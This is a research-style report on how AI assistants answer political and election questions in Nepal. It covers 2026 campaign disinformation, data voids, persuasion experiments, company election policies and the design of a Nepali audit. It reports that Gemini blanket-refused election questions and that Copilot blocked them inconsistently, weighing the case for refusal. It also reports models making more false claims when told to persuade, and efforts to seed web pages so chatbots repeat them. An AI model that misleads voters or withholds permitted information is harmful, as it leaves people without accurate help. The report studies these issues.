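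It also shows that an answer can reach people who never asked an assistant anything, and surveys of users miss these people. People who saw Thakur's post or the news reports about it read ChatGPT's sentence.

Another member, Mahabir Pun, who founded the National Innovation Center, told the House that he had just asked ChatGPT on his phone whether developed countries tax imports of the raw materials their industries need. The answer was no, and he used it to criticise Nepal's taxes. That answer is too simple, since the United States has charged tariffs on imported steel and aluminium since 2018. A third member, K. P. Khanal, was ridiculed for a committee speech on making fertiliser from "green hydrogen" that sounded like ChatGPT. Critics objected to his borrowing the idea, and there is no indication that the chemistry was wrong.

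According to one RSP member, the ruling party's whip, Krantishikha Dhital, then told RSP members to stop relying on ChatGPT for their speeches. She reportedly advised them to say nothing if they had nothing to say. Baral and Mahara take their example of a confirmed error from Australia, where a former member of South Australia's upper house had to apologise for false claims about marine litter that came from ChatGPT.

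Nepalis have also begun to debate how assistants affect voters' opinions. *Are LLMs setting up our political ideologies?* (2026), a column in The Kathmandu Post, argues that the contest for ideological influence is moving to chatbots as people give up search engines. The column does not show that assistants have changed anyone's politics in Nepal.

### False claims in the 2026 campaign

Two monitoring projects recorded the false material that circulated before the March 2026 election. Neither studied assistants, but both are useful here because an assistant that searches the web can only repeat claims that someone has published.

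Center for Media Research – Nepal analysed 102 items that fact-checkers had examined in the final month and 1,020 items that monitors in all seven provinces had flagged as doubtful. UNDP's *Use of Online Platforms in the Election of the House of Representatives* analysed 417 posts that its monitors considered high-risk and classified 223 as disinformation.

| | Fact-checked items | Items flagged in the provinces | UNDP disinformation posts |
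|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 102 | 1,020 | 223 |
| From Facebook | 87% | about 77% | 44% |
| From TikTok | 3% | about 8% | 49% |
| Made or altered with AI | A minority; no figure published | 23% | 54% |

The projects' figures on AI differ mainly because they collected posts differently. UNDP's posts came from the personal feeds of four monitors, and TikTok and Facebook tend to show people more of what they have already watched. Its count also includes real material altered with AI. The 1,020 flagged items came from a wider network, but nobody fact-checked them fully. The 102 checked items are the most reliable, although fact-checkers chose them, and about 3 per cent turned out to be accurate. None of these percentages covers everything Nepalis saw, and the center's data excludes private messages on WhatsApp or Viber.

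In the fact-checked set, edited or miscaptioned real material outnumbered AI-made fakes. One clip made Gagan Thapa, the president of the Nepali Congress, appear to dismiss the poor. It was cut from a 2022 speech in which he talked about improving their lives. On voting day, a Facebook user presented a video of a security drill held ten days earlier as footage of soldiers firing at people trying to seize a polling booth in Myagdi district.

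AI-made images, audio and video may have been more common than fact-checkers found, because their tools were limited. Such content was more common than in 2022, when fact-checkers documented none in their election work.

Assistants probably could not retrieve much of this material. Facebook and TikTok restrict automated access, so a web search is much more likely to return a news site than a post. But 9 per cent of the flagged items came from online media, and at least one online outlet published an invented quotation attributed to the RSP candidate Sobita Gautam before fact-checkers exposed it. Once a rumour appears on a news site, an assistant can find it and cite it with a link.

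### Data voids

A data void is a topic with so little reliable text about it that a few pages can determine what a search finds. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem in *Data Voids* (2018), before assistants could search the web. One of their examples is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that few people had searched for until a mass shooting there in 2017. In the first hours after the shooting, people who wanted to spread a particular story could reach anyone who looked up the town's name.

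An assistant is more likely to read false pages when there is little competing text. Suppose it reads the five pages that best match a question about a provincial candidate. If only two accurate pages exist, three false ones can fill the other places and form a majority. With 200 accurate pages, a false page would have to outrank nearly all of them to be read. Language models have also made it easy to produce fluent text in Nepali, while checking a claim still takes a person's time.

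This probably matters more for assistants than for search engines, because repeated text easily swayed models in the experiments with conflicting sources. Someone reading search results could at least notice that three unfamiliar sites carried the same story.

A false page about a candidate in Karnali costs little to publish but also has a small audience, so not many people may try it. An assistant asked a question in Maithili may find no Maithili pages and rely on Hindi or English ones instead. Nepal's parties and their supporters have a stronger motive than foreign governments to publish on local topics that have little online coverage, and no study has examined whether they write pages with assistants in mind.

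Manipulating Wikipedia would be harder to dismiss as a risk, because assistants use it heavily. In early February 2026, anonymous users repeatedly edited the Wikipedia page on the politician Swarnim Wagle to say falsely that he had become a Christian or was a pastor.

The Center for Media Research – Nepal found that Wikipedia's senior editors removed the claim, but only after people had taken screenshots. Politically aligned pages then spread the screenshots on Facebook, and many readers took the correction as proof of a cover-up. An assistant that fetched the page while the claim was still up could have repeated it with a link to Wikipedia, although there is no report that one did.

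### Websites whose claims assistants repeat

Some networks of websites publish far more than their small human readership would justify. The best known is the Pravda network, which republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Researchers suspect its operators want search engines and AI models to pick up the material.

How often this works is in dispute. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their replies. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, where 5 per cent of 416 replies from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites.

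The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard tested chatbots on false claims that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts assumed those claims were true. The test shows what can happen when a user has already heard the rumour, but it overstates the risk in ordinary conversations. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies, so it benefits from concern about the problem. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite such sites mainly when better sources are missing, and see little evidence of successful manipulation.

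Their explanation is less reassuring for Nepali than for English, although neither test included Nepali. If missing sources are the cause, assistants should be most vulnerable in languages where reliable text is scarcest, even if nobody is trying to manipulate them.

### Whether people believe the answers

People who use AI chatbots are much more likely to trust news from them. In the Reuters Institute survey, 44 per cent of chatbot users trusted such news, compared with 17 per cent of everyone else and 20 per cent of all respondents. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them, so the gap doesn't prove that using them creates trust.

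A third of people who used chatbots for news had also asked them whether a source was reliable. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Nepalis might have similar reasons to ask, but an assistant would have no neutral rating of Nepali outlets to use.

Links offer only partial protection because many users don't click them regularly. In 27 countries, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. More than half of these chatbot users clicked through less often, and people tend to overstate such habits in surveys.

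### Experiments on persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. They instructed the models to argue for a position, and compared participants' agreement with that position, rated from 0 to 100, with the agreement of a control group.

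Conversations with a model were roughly 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on average. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but a larger share of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A campaign that trained a chatbot to win votes would therefore probably get a less truthful one, even if it never asked for lies. This doesn't establish that the false claims were what persuaded people.

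Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with AI models changed support for actual candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

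Both studies used models instructed to persuade, whereas a voter who asks ChatGPT about the RSP normally gets a model without such instructions. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to that voter's. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a model that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral. Their opinions tended to shift in the direction of the model's lean, even when it went against their own party. Many of the topics were unfamiliar to them, and people's opinions of politicians they have known for years may be harder to change.

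Ordinary use can also leave people better informed. In trials with 2,858 people in Britain, Luettgau and colleagues found that conversations with AI improved political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. For a Nepali voter, the assistant should therefore be compared with the Facebook feed or partisan news site she would otherwise have used, which could be better or worse.

None of these experiments took place in a low-resource language, and apparently no other published persuasion experiment with assistants has either. Polish is the nearest case, but it has far more digital text than Nepali. Models might be less persuasive in Nepali because they can supply fewer facts about Nepal's politics. But their answers might also contain more invented facts, which readers would have fewer ways to check. The existing results don't show which effect would be stronger.

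### From opinions to votes

No study has measured how many votes an assistant's errors have changed, in Nepal or apparently anywhere else. The persuasion experiments recorded opinions and stated preferences, and part of the effect fades. In the Hackenburg experiments, a little over a third of it remained after a month.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing figures. According to UNDP, Nepalis cast 11.17 million votes for constituency candidates in March 2026. Multiplying that number by the share of voters at each step gives the number of votes changed:

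| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who use an assistant | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Users who ask about their vote | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| Of these, users who get an answer that wrongly favours one party | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Of these, users who change their vote | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Votes changed | about 40 | about 700 | about 27,000 |

Only two of these percentages, Microsoft's 14 per cent for Nepal and the 32 per cent of British chatbot users, come from data. The others are assumptions, and the results differ by a factor of almost 700. The calculation also treats every error as favouring the same party, but in practice some would cancel out.

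Even the high case averages only about 160 votes in each of the 165 constituencies, which would matter in very close races but could not explain the RSP's landslide. Errors may be unevenly spread, though, and if assistants always omitted a new candidate when asked about one constituency, the effect there could be much larger than the national average. Wrong information about voting rules could also keep people from casting a valid vote without changing anyone's opinion.

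Damage to trust is harder to calculate. Of the 223 disinformation posts in the UNDP data, 16 seemed intended to keep people from voting and 12 to discredit the election or the Election Commission. An assistant that repeated the Myagdi rumour on voting day could have frightened someone into staying at home. Center for Media Research – Nepal did not study effects on voters, but it cites Pathak and Prajapati, who assessed the 2022 elections and concluded that fears of misinformation discouraging voters or undermining the results had proved unfounded. In 2022, assistants that could search the web were not yet widely used.

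## Company policies and official rules: when assistants decline, and in which languages

A company that expects its assistant to make mistakes about an election can have it decline the question, send the voter to the electoral authority, or search the web and answer with links. In 2024 the large companies chose different options. By late 2026 most were answering election questions, with extra safeguards for voters in the United States and a few for voters in Brazil. None of their election policies mentions Nepal or Nepali.

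### The blocks of 2024

Google had the strictest policy. It announced limits on Gemini's election answers in the United States in December 2023 and applied them worldwide in March 2024, as TechCentral, a South African news site, reported. Users who asked about elections got a message that Gemini was still learning how to answer and that they could try Google Search. The message did not name an electoral authority. Google later extended the limits to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. OpenAI let ChatGPT answer election questions and focused on directing people to reliable voting information (OpenAI, 2024).

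In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch and colleagues measured how often assistants blocked questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They asked Microsoft's Copilot 100 questions in each of ten European languages, twice, and tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand in five of those languages. Gemini answered 2 per cent of the questions, while ChatGPT blocked almost none.

Copilot's blocking depended heavily on the language. It blocked 93 per cent of questions about the European election in English and 23 per cent in Greek. For questions about the American election, it blocked 96 per cent in English and 20 per cent in German. German text is abundant online, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the gap.

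Whether Copilot blocked a question also depended on its wording. Across five languages, it blocked 71.8 per cent of questions with European election terms and 91 per cent of matching questions with American ones. In Dutch, the figures were 39 and 74 per cent. This suggests that the filter responded to particular terms and covered the American ones better. A similar filter for Nepal would have to recognise Nepali election terms in both Devanagari and Latin letters.

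When the researchers repeated part of the test three months later, Copilot blocked about 30 per cent of questions in each of the four languages they tried. The rate in English had previously been 90 per cent. Microsoft had made the filter more consistent across languages but much weaker, and the researchers discovered this only by chance.

In the same period, an outside test led Microsoft to strengthen the filter in German. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, by the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, covers three German state elections in September 2024 and almost 600,000 responses from several models. Copilot blocked about 35 per cent of questions in August and about 80 per cent after AlgorithmWatch reported its findings to Microsoft. It still blocked questions about parties and candidates less often, and some kinds only 2 per cent of the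 time. No group appears to have published a comparable test in Nepali, so a gap in the Nepali filter could easily go unnoticed.

AlgorithmWatch also found that Google's block covered the public Gemini chatbot but not the programming interface that other developers use. Between 45 and 60 per cent of the answers Gemini gave through that interface were inaccurate. If a Nepali company had built a voter-information app on Gemini at that time, the block would not have applied to it.

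### Gemini starts answering

Gemini refused 73 per cent of the questions in the Ghana audit of November 2024, and every answer it gave was wrong or partly wrong. It also refused election questions around Germany's federal election in February 2025. Two months later it answered the Sri Lankan auditors. Democracy Reporting International suggested that Google either had changed its policy or was deciding country by country whether Gemini should answer.

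Later evidence suggests that Google changed its policy on election questions in some products but not others. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found in June that Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, now responded to these questions. In a quick test, the default Google results page still showed no AI text for them.

### What the companies promise in 2026

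In its standing global policy, *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, Google promises answers with direct links to official sources, and a range of perspectives when a user asks for an opinion. The policy contains no rule that Gemini should decline election questions, and it lists no languages.

The firmest promises apply to the United States and depend on one supplier, Democracy Works, an American non-profit that collects registration deadlines, polling places and similar details from state and local officials. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) announced that Google would use this data in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. The Gemini integration was still to come, in September, according to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

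OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar connection in ChatGPT, live by 20 October. It also describes vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil. For other countries, OpenAI promises only to keep improving web search with source links. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that appears when someone asks Claude about registration, polling places or election dates. The banner links American users to a Democracy Works site. Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil and hopes to add other countries.

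Meta and Microsoft have published much less. Meta (2026) covers advertising, labels for AI-made content, and voting reminders on Facebook and Instagram, but has no rule for how its assistant, Meta AI, answers questions. Microsoft's general note on Copilot (Microsoft, 2026) has no election rule. It explains that the assistant bases some answers on high-ranking web pages, with links.

| Company | Election questions to the assistant | Countries with special arrangements | Languages |
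|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Answers, with official links | United States | None named |
| OpenAI | Answers, with search and links | United States; Brazil for results only | US voting data "across languages", with no list |
| Anthropic | Answers, with search if switched on, plus a banner | United States; Brazil planned | None named |
| Meta | No stated rule | None for the assistant | None named for the assistant |
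| Microsoft | No stated election rule; general web search | None for Copilot | English performed best at release |

OpenAI's phrase "across languages" applies to American elections. A Nepali-speaking citizen in Texas may therefore get officially sourced registration details in Nepali, while a voter in Kathmandu gets whatever a web search finds. For voters in Nepal to get the same service, someone would need to supply official voting information there, as Democracy Works does in the United States.

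Smaller companies vary widely. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, which makes Grok, and cites a report that Grok readily endorses candidates.

### Tests of neutrality and search

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias before release. Anthropic reports even-handedness scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's election policy mentions its test but gives no score. Neither company specifies in its election policy which languages it tested, so a high score is not evidence that a model answers even-handedly in Nepali. Anthropic has published its questions and method, so others could translate the questions.

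Anthropic also measured how often Claude searched the web when asked about the American midterms. With more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 searched 92 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 per cent. The company says it tested questions about elections around the world, but it published figures only for the United States. The figures also measure only whether Claude searched, not what it found. In the BBC news test, assistants searched for answers to Hindi questions and often found the wrong page.

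### How the promises have held up

The best evidence on referrals to official sites comes from the United States. In the second round of its test, in January and February 2026, States United also recorded how often the assistants pointed voters to these sites. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4 per cent of its replies. The share was 88.2 per cent for replies about polling places, where ChatGPT had little choice because it could not know the user's address, but only 33.6 per cent for the others.

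During the study, Google changed how it answered many election questions. Its AI summaries had averaged about 225 words and mentioned the official state site 55.6 per cent of the time. From around 2 February, many election questions produced only a list of links under a nine-word line, and the share that mentioned the state site fell to zero. The fall partly reflects how mentions were counted, because a bare list has no text in which to recommend a site. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, and some may well have led to official pages, but the lists gave voters no guidance on which links to trust. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still produced full summaries on the same days.

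These tests came before Google and OpenAI connected their assistants to official American data, so the referral rates may have risen since. The tests still show that a company can change what voters see in the middle of an election year without announcing it. A Nepali voter would be even less likely to learn of such a change.

Claude's promised neutrality is harder to check. Anthropic wants Claude's answers to help people reach their own conclusions instead of steering them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles Democrat who asked Claude how she could vote strategically to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the mayoral run-off. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. She had stated her goal and asked for advice, so the reply isn't clear evidence of bias, but it shows that Claude can still recommend a candidate by name under a neutrality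 rule.

### Whether an assistant should decline

Democracy Reporting International prefers no answer to a wrong one, because a user who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. After the Ghana audit, it recommended that assistants answer election questions only once developers have trained and verified them for the purpose. Stanusch and colleagues also favour strict blocking, applied equally in every language, unless companies find another effective safeguard.

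AlgorithmWatch adds that general warnings to check the information are of little use, since many people want an easy answer from an assistant. It is most concerned about new parties and little-known candidates. In its German study, models invented names for a new party, Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, and merged candidates with other people of the same name. Nepal's RSP is also young, and many Nepali politicians share surnames, so the same errors seem likely there.

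The main objection to refusals is that they take help from people who have few other sources. A voter in Karnali may have no local reporting and no fact-check of the rumour she has heard. Sending her to an official site helps only if the site is up to date and she can read it. In Sri Lanka, Democracy Reporting International advised voters to use official websites, although its audit had found that these lacked current information on candidates. A Maithili speaker in Nepal would probably be sent to a page in Nepali or English.

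A simple calculation shows how much depends on where the voter goes next. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong one costs her 3, and whatever she finds after a refusal is worth *v*. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, answering is better than refusing when

p − 3(1 − p) > v, or p > (3 + v) / 4

| What happens after a refusal | Assumed v | Accuracy needed to justify answering |
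|---|---|---|
| She finds a current official page in her language | 0.9 | 97.5% |
| She finds nothing | 0 | 75% |
| She relies on a misleading partisan page | −0.5 | 62.5% |

The values are assumptions, and a missed registration deadline could do far more harm than a value of 3 implies. With these values, ChatGPT's accuracy in Akan in 2024 (18 per cent) was too low to justify answering in any of the three cases. Its accuracy in English in Ghana (73 per cent) was high enough only if the alternative was a misleading page. Newer models may well meet the lower thresholds in Nepali, but nobody has measured this.

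The strict argument for refusal also leaves out a compromise, in which an assistant gives its answer together with an official link, as ChatGPT and Claude now do for American voters. The link helps only people who click it, and surveys suggest that many people rarely do. For some questions, the assistant could reasonably give only the link. One example is the current list of candidates, which changes until nominations close.

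OpenAI and Anthropic have another reason to avoid refusals, since both count them against a model in their bias tests. Bernard doubts that declining to discuss a subject is a sign of political bias. That depends on whether the assistant refuses questions about all parties equally. An assistant that declined every question about Nepal's parties would not directly favour any of them. But if a filter recognised the names of the Congress and the UML and missed the RSP's, voters could ask only about the RSP.

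### What official rules cover

The European Union comes closest to regulating an assistant's election answers. Its Digital Services Act requires search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections. Stanusch and colleagues conclude that this covers Copilot because Microsoft built it into Bing. They find Gemini's position less clear because it has a separate website. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for any language.

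Companies also report on their safeguards under a related EU code. In *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), Microsoft states that Bing lowers the ranking of sites linked to state influence operations and steers users towards authoritative pages, and that the same measures apply to Bing's AI features. The report also describes attempts to exploit data voids about the war in Ukraine. Microsoft has no similar duty to report on Nepal.

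In March 2024, India asked technology companies to get government approval before releasing "unreliable" AI tools and to label them as liable to give wrong answers, according to TechCentral. It dropped the approval requirement within weeks. That requirement would have applied directly to assistants' answers, but it would also have given a government facing an election a say over which assistants voters could use.

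Electoral authorities in smaller countries have little influence over the companies. International IDEA's *Lessons on AI from Francophone and Lusophone Africa to the world #6* reports on a Dakar workshop for election officials and civic groups. At the workshop, which Microsoft and OpenAI supported, participants complained that electoral authorities have little access to the systems social media platforms use to moderate and rank content. The report also warns that rules imported from elsewhere may not suit a region's many languages. Nepal's Election Commission would face both problems if it wanted to correct what an assistant tells voters.

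Nepal's rules appear to treat AI mainly as a way of making content. The cabinet approved a national AI policy in August 2025, but it sets goals for government and is not a law enforceable against OpenAI or Google. The Election Commission's code of conduct for the March 2026 election governed how parties, candidates and the media behaved during the campaign. It could apply to a candidate who published a fake video, but apparently not to a chatbot that gave a voter the wrong polling date.

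A newer measure, the National Advertising Policy, regulates AI-generated advertisements, influencer marketing and sponsored content, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal brings social media, AI advertising under new national policy* (2026). An assistant's ordinary answers don't fall into any of these categories. The policy might matter if companies sold political advertising inside their assistants, but OpenAI currently bans political ads on its platform.

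In late November 2026 Bhojraj Pokharel, a former chief election commissioner, called for compulsory watermarks on AI-made material and heavy fines for people who misuse AI in elections, according to Online Khabar. A watermark is a hidden or visible mark that identifies content as AI-made. Watermarks could help fact-checkers identify synthetic videos if the people who make the videos use tools that add the mark and then leave it in place. They would not have helped with the edited clip of Gagan Thapa's 2022 speech, which was real footage.

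Watermarks would help even less with an assistant's answers, because the user already knows that AI wrote them. When Deputy Speaker Thakur posted a sentence about a judge, for instance, people knew that ChatGPT had written it.

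## Designing a sound test of political answers in Nepali

Nepali still lacks an election audit of AI assistants, but a small organisation in Nepal could run one. *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, the National Democratic Institute's 2026 guide for citizen groups that observe elections, recommends testing the assistants most used in the country, with much the same procedure that the auditors in Ghana and Sri Lanka followed. The institute, an American non-profit, expects that a few trained researchers could do this from an office. The guide doesn't specify how many questions to ask or how to grade claims that parties dispute, so the organisation would have to decide both.

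### The questions

A workable set has 260 questions of four types.

| Type | Number | Example | Basis for the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting procedure | 100 | How many ballots will I get for the House of Representatives? | Election law and the Election Commission's current instructions |
| Current facts | 100 | Which party leads the government? | Official results, the gazette, parliament's records |
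| Party positions | 30 | What does the RSP want to do about the provinces? | Manifestos and recorded statements |
| Disputed claims | 30 | Does the Press Council ordinance threaten press freedom? | A record of who asserts what |

Nepali speakers should write the questions in Nepali, starting from what people ask at voter education sessions. Translators then produce the English versions, and a second person checks that each pair means the same thing. The slant experiments translated from English into Nepali, and a statement about race became one about caste.

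The 200 questions on procedure and current facts also need versions in the other scripts and languages Nepalis type in. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of questions in the Nepali health study were in Romanised Nepali (Nepali in the Latin alphabet), 23 per cent in Devanagari and 16 per cent in English. It also cites a test in which a strong model scored 9.5 points lower on Romanised messages than on Devanagari ones.

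| Form | "Who is the prime minister of Nepal?" |
|---|---|
| Nepali in Devanagari | नेपालको प्रधानमन्त्री को हो? |
| Romanised Nepali | nepal ko pradhanmantri ko ho? |
| Mixed Nepali and English | Nepal ko current PM ko ho? |
| Maithili | नेपालक प्रधानमन्त्री के छथि? |

Romanised Nepali has no standard spelling, so neatly spelled test questions would probably be easier than real ones. *LipiMix* (2026), a collection of 444,116 Romanised sentences from YouTube and Facebook comments, is a good source of everyday spellings, such as *hunxa* where formal romanisation has *hunchha*. The writers should also set a fixed share of English words for the mixed versions, because 17 models tested in *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) became steadily less accurate as more English entered questions in Romanised Indian languages. The Maithili writers should come from Nepal, because Indian speakers may use different names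 for election offices and documents.

### Reference answers

For questions about procedure and current facts, researchers should write the reference answers before they see any replies. Each answer needs the official wording, its date in both calendars, and a list of the points a complete reply must contain. For the question about ballots, a complete reply mentions both the candidate ballot and the party-list ballot. The list defines "incomplete" and avoids the overlapping middle grades of the Ghana audit.

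Some answers depend on the election calendar. The National Democratic Institute gives the example of polling places, which an assistant cannot name until the authorities publish the list. Until then, the correct reply is that the list has not been published.

For party positions, researchers ask the same question about every party, so that graders can compare how much detail and criticism each one gets.

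Because no document settles a disputed claim, the reference for such a claim is a record of who asserts it, who denies it, what evidence each side offers, and what nobody disputes. For the Press Council ordinance, the record would include the text the cabinet sent to the president, the cabinet's reasons, the objections of the journalists' federation, and the president's decision to hold the ordinance back.

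People with different party sympathies should agree on this record. In the United States, *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026) similarly had one Democrat, one Republican and one independent label each of 2,000 comments about vaccines. In Nepal, the obvious camps at the end of 2026 are supporters of the RSP, the Congress and the UML. The annotators don't have to agree on who is right, but each checks that the record states their own side's case fairly and that the sources for the other sides' cases exist.

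### Measuring agreement across party lines

Two annotators who call almost every reply fair will often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people grade 100 replies as fair or partisan. Each calls 90 of them fair, and they give the same grade to 90. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Perfect agreement would give a κ of 1. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two annotators and with missing grades. Many researchers treat an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

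How well annotators agree depends heavily on what they have to judge. In *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026), three native speakers labelled 300 Nepali YouTube comments about migration. They agreed fairly well on whether a comment took a position, but less well on what the position was. The table adds results from the Nepali health study, from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to questions about statutes, and from *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026).

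| What people judged | Source | Agreement (κ or α) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a legal answer was right, with the official answer at hand | *Beyond Case Law* | 0.88 |
| Whether a Nepali health answer was right | Sharma and colleagues | 0.87 |
| The same, with "partially accurate" as a third grade | Sharma and colleagues | 0.76 |
| Whether a Nepali comment took a position on migration | Nyachhyon and colleagues | 0.64 |
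| The position, motive, values and emotion in the comment | Nyachhyon and colleagues | 0.42 |
| The political position of a single argument | *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* | 0.31 |

Graders should therefore answer narrow questions, such as whether a reply leaves out a party's main argument, and not whether it is biased overall.

A pilot can show whether annotators disagree along party lines. Two annotators from each of the three camps grade the same 60 replies. If annotators from the same camp agree with each other but not with the rest, the disagreement is political. If they disagree as much within camps as between them, the instructions are probably unclear.

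Political opponents can agree about slant. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans rated AI answers, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats. But these were large groups, and a panel of three could easily include someone with unusual views.

Party names can also sway a grader. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found this effect in language models that judged political statements, and earlier research found it in human coders. Researchers could replace the names with "Party A" and "Party B" in a sample of replies and check whether the grades change.

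Graders will still disagree about some replies. Stanley and colleagues used a majority vote. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer procedure at Forum AI, where a senior expert settles most disagreements and a larger panel decides the hardest ones, by vote if necessary. Voting is a poor way to settle disputes between supporters of Nepal's parties, because those of the Congress and the UML, which both lost to the RSP, could outvote the RSP's supporter every time. It would be better to keep disputed replies out of the main results and publish how each camp graded them.

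### When an AI model can do the grading

Grading by hand is slow. The four experts in the Nepali health study had more than 30,000 replies to label and could not routinely review each other's work. An AI grader is much faster, but its reliability in Nepali is uncertain.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments of whether replies in 12 South Asian languages were safe with people's judgments. Agreement, measured by kappa, was lowest in Nepali, at 0.57, and highest in Hindi, at 0.69. With only about 250 replies per language, the ranking is rough, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

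Newer models did better on the migration comments. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat individual native speakers on comments where the other speakers agreed, but only when the models could answer that a comment took no position. When they had to choose a position, they agreed with each other more than the native speakers did (0.72 against 0.55) and were often wrong. They assigned positions to the 39 per cent of comments in which native speakers found none. Agreement among AI graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and so is a single grader's consistency. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories in African languages, found that an AI grader mostly repeated its own verdicts but matched human ones poorly.

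The biggest danger is a grader that is stricter in one language than in another. On one set of questions in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), an AI grader accepted Hindi answers at a rate 14 percentage points lower than people did, but accepted English answers at the same rate as people. If a grader had the same bias in Nepali, the test would show a 14-point gap between Nepali and English even if the answers were equally accurate.

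The Hindi figure comes from only about 50 answers, and AI graders can also be too generous. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 scored text too high, especially in lower-resource languages. The survey describes a Nepali study that used GPT-4o as its only grader and never compared the grades with human ones. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o was the most consistent model across languages, but its kappa was no higher than 0.54.

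One possible remedy is to translate the replies into English before grading. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation, AI graders saw only English back-translations and agreed with people as well for low-resource languages as for others. But translation can introduce errors into election answers, as when Google's software turned the RSP into an Indian organisation. A grader reading that English might reject a correct Nepali reply, and a grader could also miss bad Nepali. Even without translation, AI graders in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, tracked native speakers' scores for grammar but not reliably for the overall quality of the language.

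For the factual questions, an AI model can still do a first round of grading if it is given one reply at a time with the reference answer, and is allowed to answer "cannot tell". In *Beyond Case Law*, an AI grader wrongly rejected 10.8 per cent of all replies but wrongly accepted only 0.9 per cent. If the same pattern holds in Nepali, people can catch most mistakes by rechecking every rejected reply and a tenth of the accepted ones. To test whether it holds, two people should first grade 300 replies, half in Nepali and half in English, without seeing the AI's grades.

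Human graders should assess all replies in Maithili, since there seems to be no evidence on AI graders in that language. They should also assess all replies about party positions and disputed claims. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covered ten Indian languages, AI and human graders agreed least on culturally specific questions.

### How many questions

The Ghana audit had 11 questions per language and the Sri Lankan one 18, too few to detect anything but very large differences. Suppose an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Nepali. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. With different questions in each language, the number of independent questions per language is

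n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. Detecting a smaller difference would take far more questions, about 1,090 per language for a fall from 80 to 75 per cent.

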